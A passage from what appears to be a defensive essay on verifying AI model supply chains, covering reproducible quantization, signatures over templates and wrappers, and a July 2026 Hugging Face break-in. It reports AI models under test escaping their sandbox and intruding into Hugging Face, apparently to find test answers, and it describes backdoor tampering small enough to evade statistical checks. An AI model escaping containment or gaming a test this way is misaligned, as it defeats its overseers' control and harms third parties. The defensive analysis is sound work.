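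One reply is to reduce how much people have to take on trust. Much of the work around training gives the same result every time if the software versions are fixed: filtering a dataset, removing customers' names from tickets, splitting text into tokens, and merging an adapter into its base model. The company can record a digest before and after each step, and an auditor can repeat any of them. Someone who wanted to add poisoned dialogues would then have to leave them in the declared dataset, where a reviewer might see them, or insert them during the training run, which these checks don't cover.

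One can also object to the third step. An auditor could train the model five times, measure how much the results differ, and check whether the published model differs from them by much more. This should expose a developer who used an entirely different dataset, but it is much less likely to expose a backdoor. Liu and Tsai tried statistical comparisons on an easier problem, quantized files, where untampered copies differ only because of rounding. Tampering scattered over fewer than about 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million weights in a model with 7 billion, could pass for ordinary variation. A carefully targeted edit went undetected. Independent training runs differ far more than quantized copies do, so an attacker could hide tampering more easily.

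The record can also come from secure hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The developer then can't swap the dataset and sign a false record without breaking the chip's protection. Customers have to trust the chip's maker instead, which usually has less to gain from lying about a particular model.

The argument is right about its central case, the training of a large model. There a customer has to trust a signer, and hardware can at best supply a more disinterested one. But the argument is wrong to treat the whole record as equally uncheckable. The steps before and after training can often be repeated, and quantization is one of the most neglected of these.

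### Quantized copies that nobody can trace to the original

Many people run a smaller, quantized copy of a model instead of the file the developer signed. A volunteer often makes this copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The volunteer could sign it, but this would show only who made it. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest volunteer can validly sign a copy that contains a backdoor.

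To link the copy to the original, someone has to repeat the quantization. Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluded two that had no weights, and looked for the information needed to repeat it. The original weights and any calibration data, which guides the rounding, were available for 148 of the remaining 198. None recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and its settings. GGUF has no field for it, and only 19 model cards named the release of the quantization program.

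They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. The published information was not enough to reproduce any quantized file of the main type. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight files were identical to the originals on one common type of processor, and five were on another.

One missing detail was whether the build of the quantizing program rounds after each multiplication and addition or only once, after both. If a computer kept one decimal place, 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.03 would give 1.4 with two roundings and 1.5 with one. The other detail, which mattered for some models, was how many digits the publisher had kept in each table of weights.

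This is much more hopeful than zero out of 198 suggests. Unlike training, quantization takes little compute to repeat, and a single compiler setting produced identical files on all the platforms tested. The setting caused almost no loss of quality, raising a standard measure of prediction error by 0.06%. Publishers mainly need to use that setting and record the other details needed to repeat the process. Until they do, the safest choice for the company is to do its own quantization of the signed model and record the digests of both files.

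Even if quantizing the original again reproduces the copy exactly, the copy may be unsafe. An attacker could have designed the original so that even honest quantization activates a backdoor, which would then appear in both results.

### Signatures that cover only the weights

A model's answers also depend on files such as its chat template and configuration, and on the wrapper, the code that prepares the prompt and formats the reply. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, write that developers routinely verify weights but protect these other files only weakly. They tested fifteen language and image-reading models and showed that someone who controls the wrapper and its configuration can change the replies without touching the weights. An attacker can also write the wrapper and configuration so that neither looks suspicious when reviewed alone.

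In one scenario, an attacker takes a genuine model, adds an altered wrapper and uploads the bundle again. A company that checks only the weights against the original developer's digest will find a match.

Developers can avoid this mistake with the OpenSSF format, because its manifest can list every file in the folder. Liu and Tsai note that such signatures also cover whatever else the repository ships. But the signature won't cover everything in use if a developer signs only the weights, if the wrapper comes from somewhere else, or if engineers edit a template after verifying it. The support assistant's engineers wrote their own refund instructions into the template, so the base model's developer can't vouch for that file. The company has to sign its final combination of weights, tokenizer, template, configuration and gateway settings, and check all of it when the service starts. In the graph,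 each signature should be attached to the specific files it covers, because a single "signed" label on the base model wouldn't show which files those are.

### When the distributor is compromised

These checks matter most when an attacker breaks into the site everyone downloads from. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's solutions.

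Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that intruders got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's systems process uploaded datasets, and two flaws let this one run code on a processing machine. From there the intruders collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal computer clusters. At the time of publication, the company had not yet identified the attackers.

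Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the account's summary, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives more detail on the company's findings.

| Part of Hugging Face | What the intruders reached | What the company found about changes |
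|---|---|---|
| Customers' content | Five datasets, apparently connected with the test | No other customer-facing models, datasets or hosted applications affected |
| Records of dataset searches | Read access to operational data | No writing to the database |
| Internal source code | Permission to write | No unauthorised changes |
| Public models, datasets and applications | No access reported beyond the five datasets | No evidence of tampering |
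| Published packages and container images | No modified release reported | Verified clean; digests matched the expected ones |

Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against combining claims about access, modification and publication in one reassuring sentence. The intruders had write access to source code, though Hugging Face found no sign that they changed it. They also read a store of 136 keys. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

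On 16 July, Hugging Face said that it had "no evidence of tampering" with public models and that it had verified its own packages and images as clean. The second statement is stronger, because a match with an expected digest is positive evidence that a file is unchanged, while a search that finds no tampering depends on how complete the logs are. Both findings come from Hugging Face's own investigation, though it also brought in outside forensic specialists.

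Suppose the intruders had replaced the support assistant's base model. If the company had downloaded the model in June and kept its digest, the engineers could have detected the change by downloading the model again and comparing digests. The version already in service would have been unaffected. But if they had first downloaded the model on 12 July, while the intruders were inside, a digest from the hub would have shown only that the download was complete. The hub's malware warnings, the model card and the tags that programs use to build lineage graphs would have been equally doubtful, since an attacker with enough control of the hub could change them all.

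A developer's signature would still have worked if the private key was kept outside the hub. An attacker could replace the model but could not produce a valid signature for the new one. They could delete the signature, though, so the program checking the model has to reject unsigned files from a developer who normally signs. An attacker could also serve an old release that the developer signed before discovering a flaw in it. To prevent this, the engineers need the digest of the exact release they want, from the developer's website or another source that doesn't depend on the hub.

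If the developer has never signed anything, the engineers can ask other users who downloaded the same release before 9 July for the digest of their copy. A match would show that nobody changed the file during the break-in, but not who originally uploaded it or what they trained it on.
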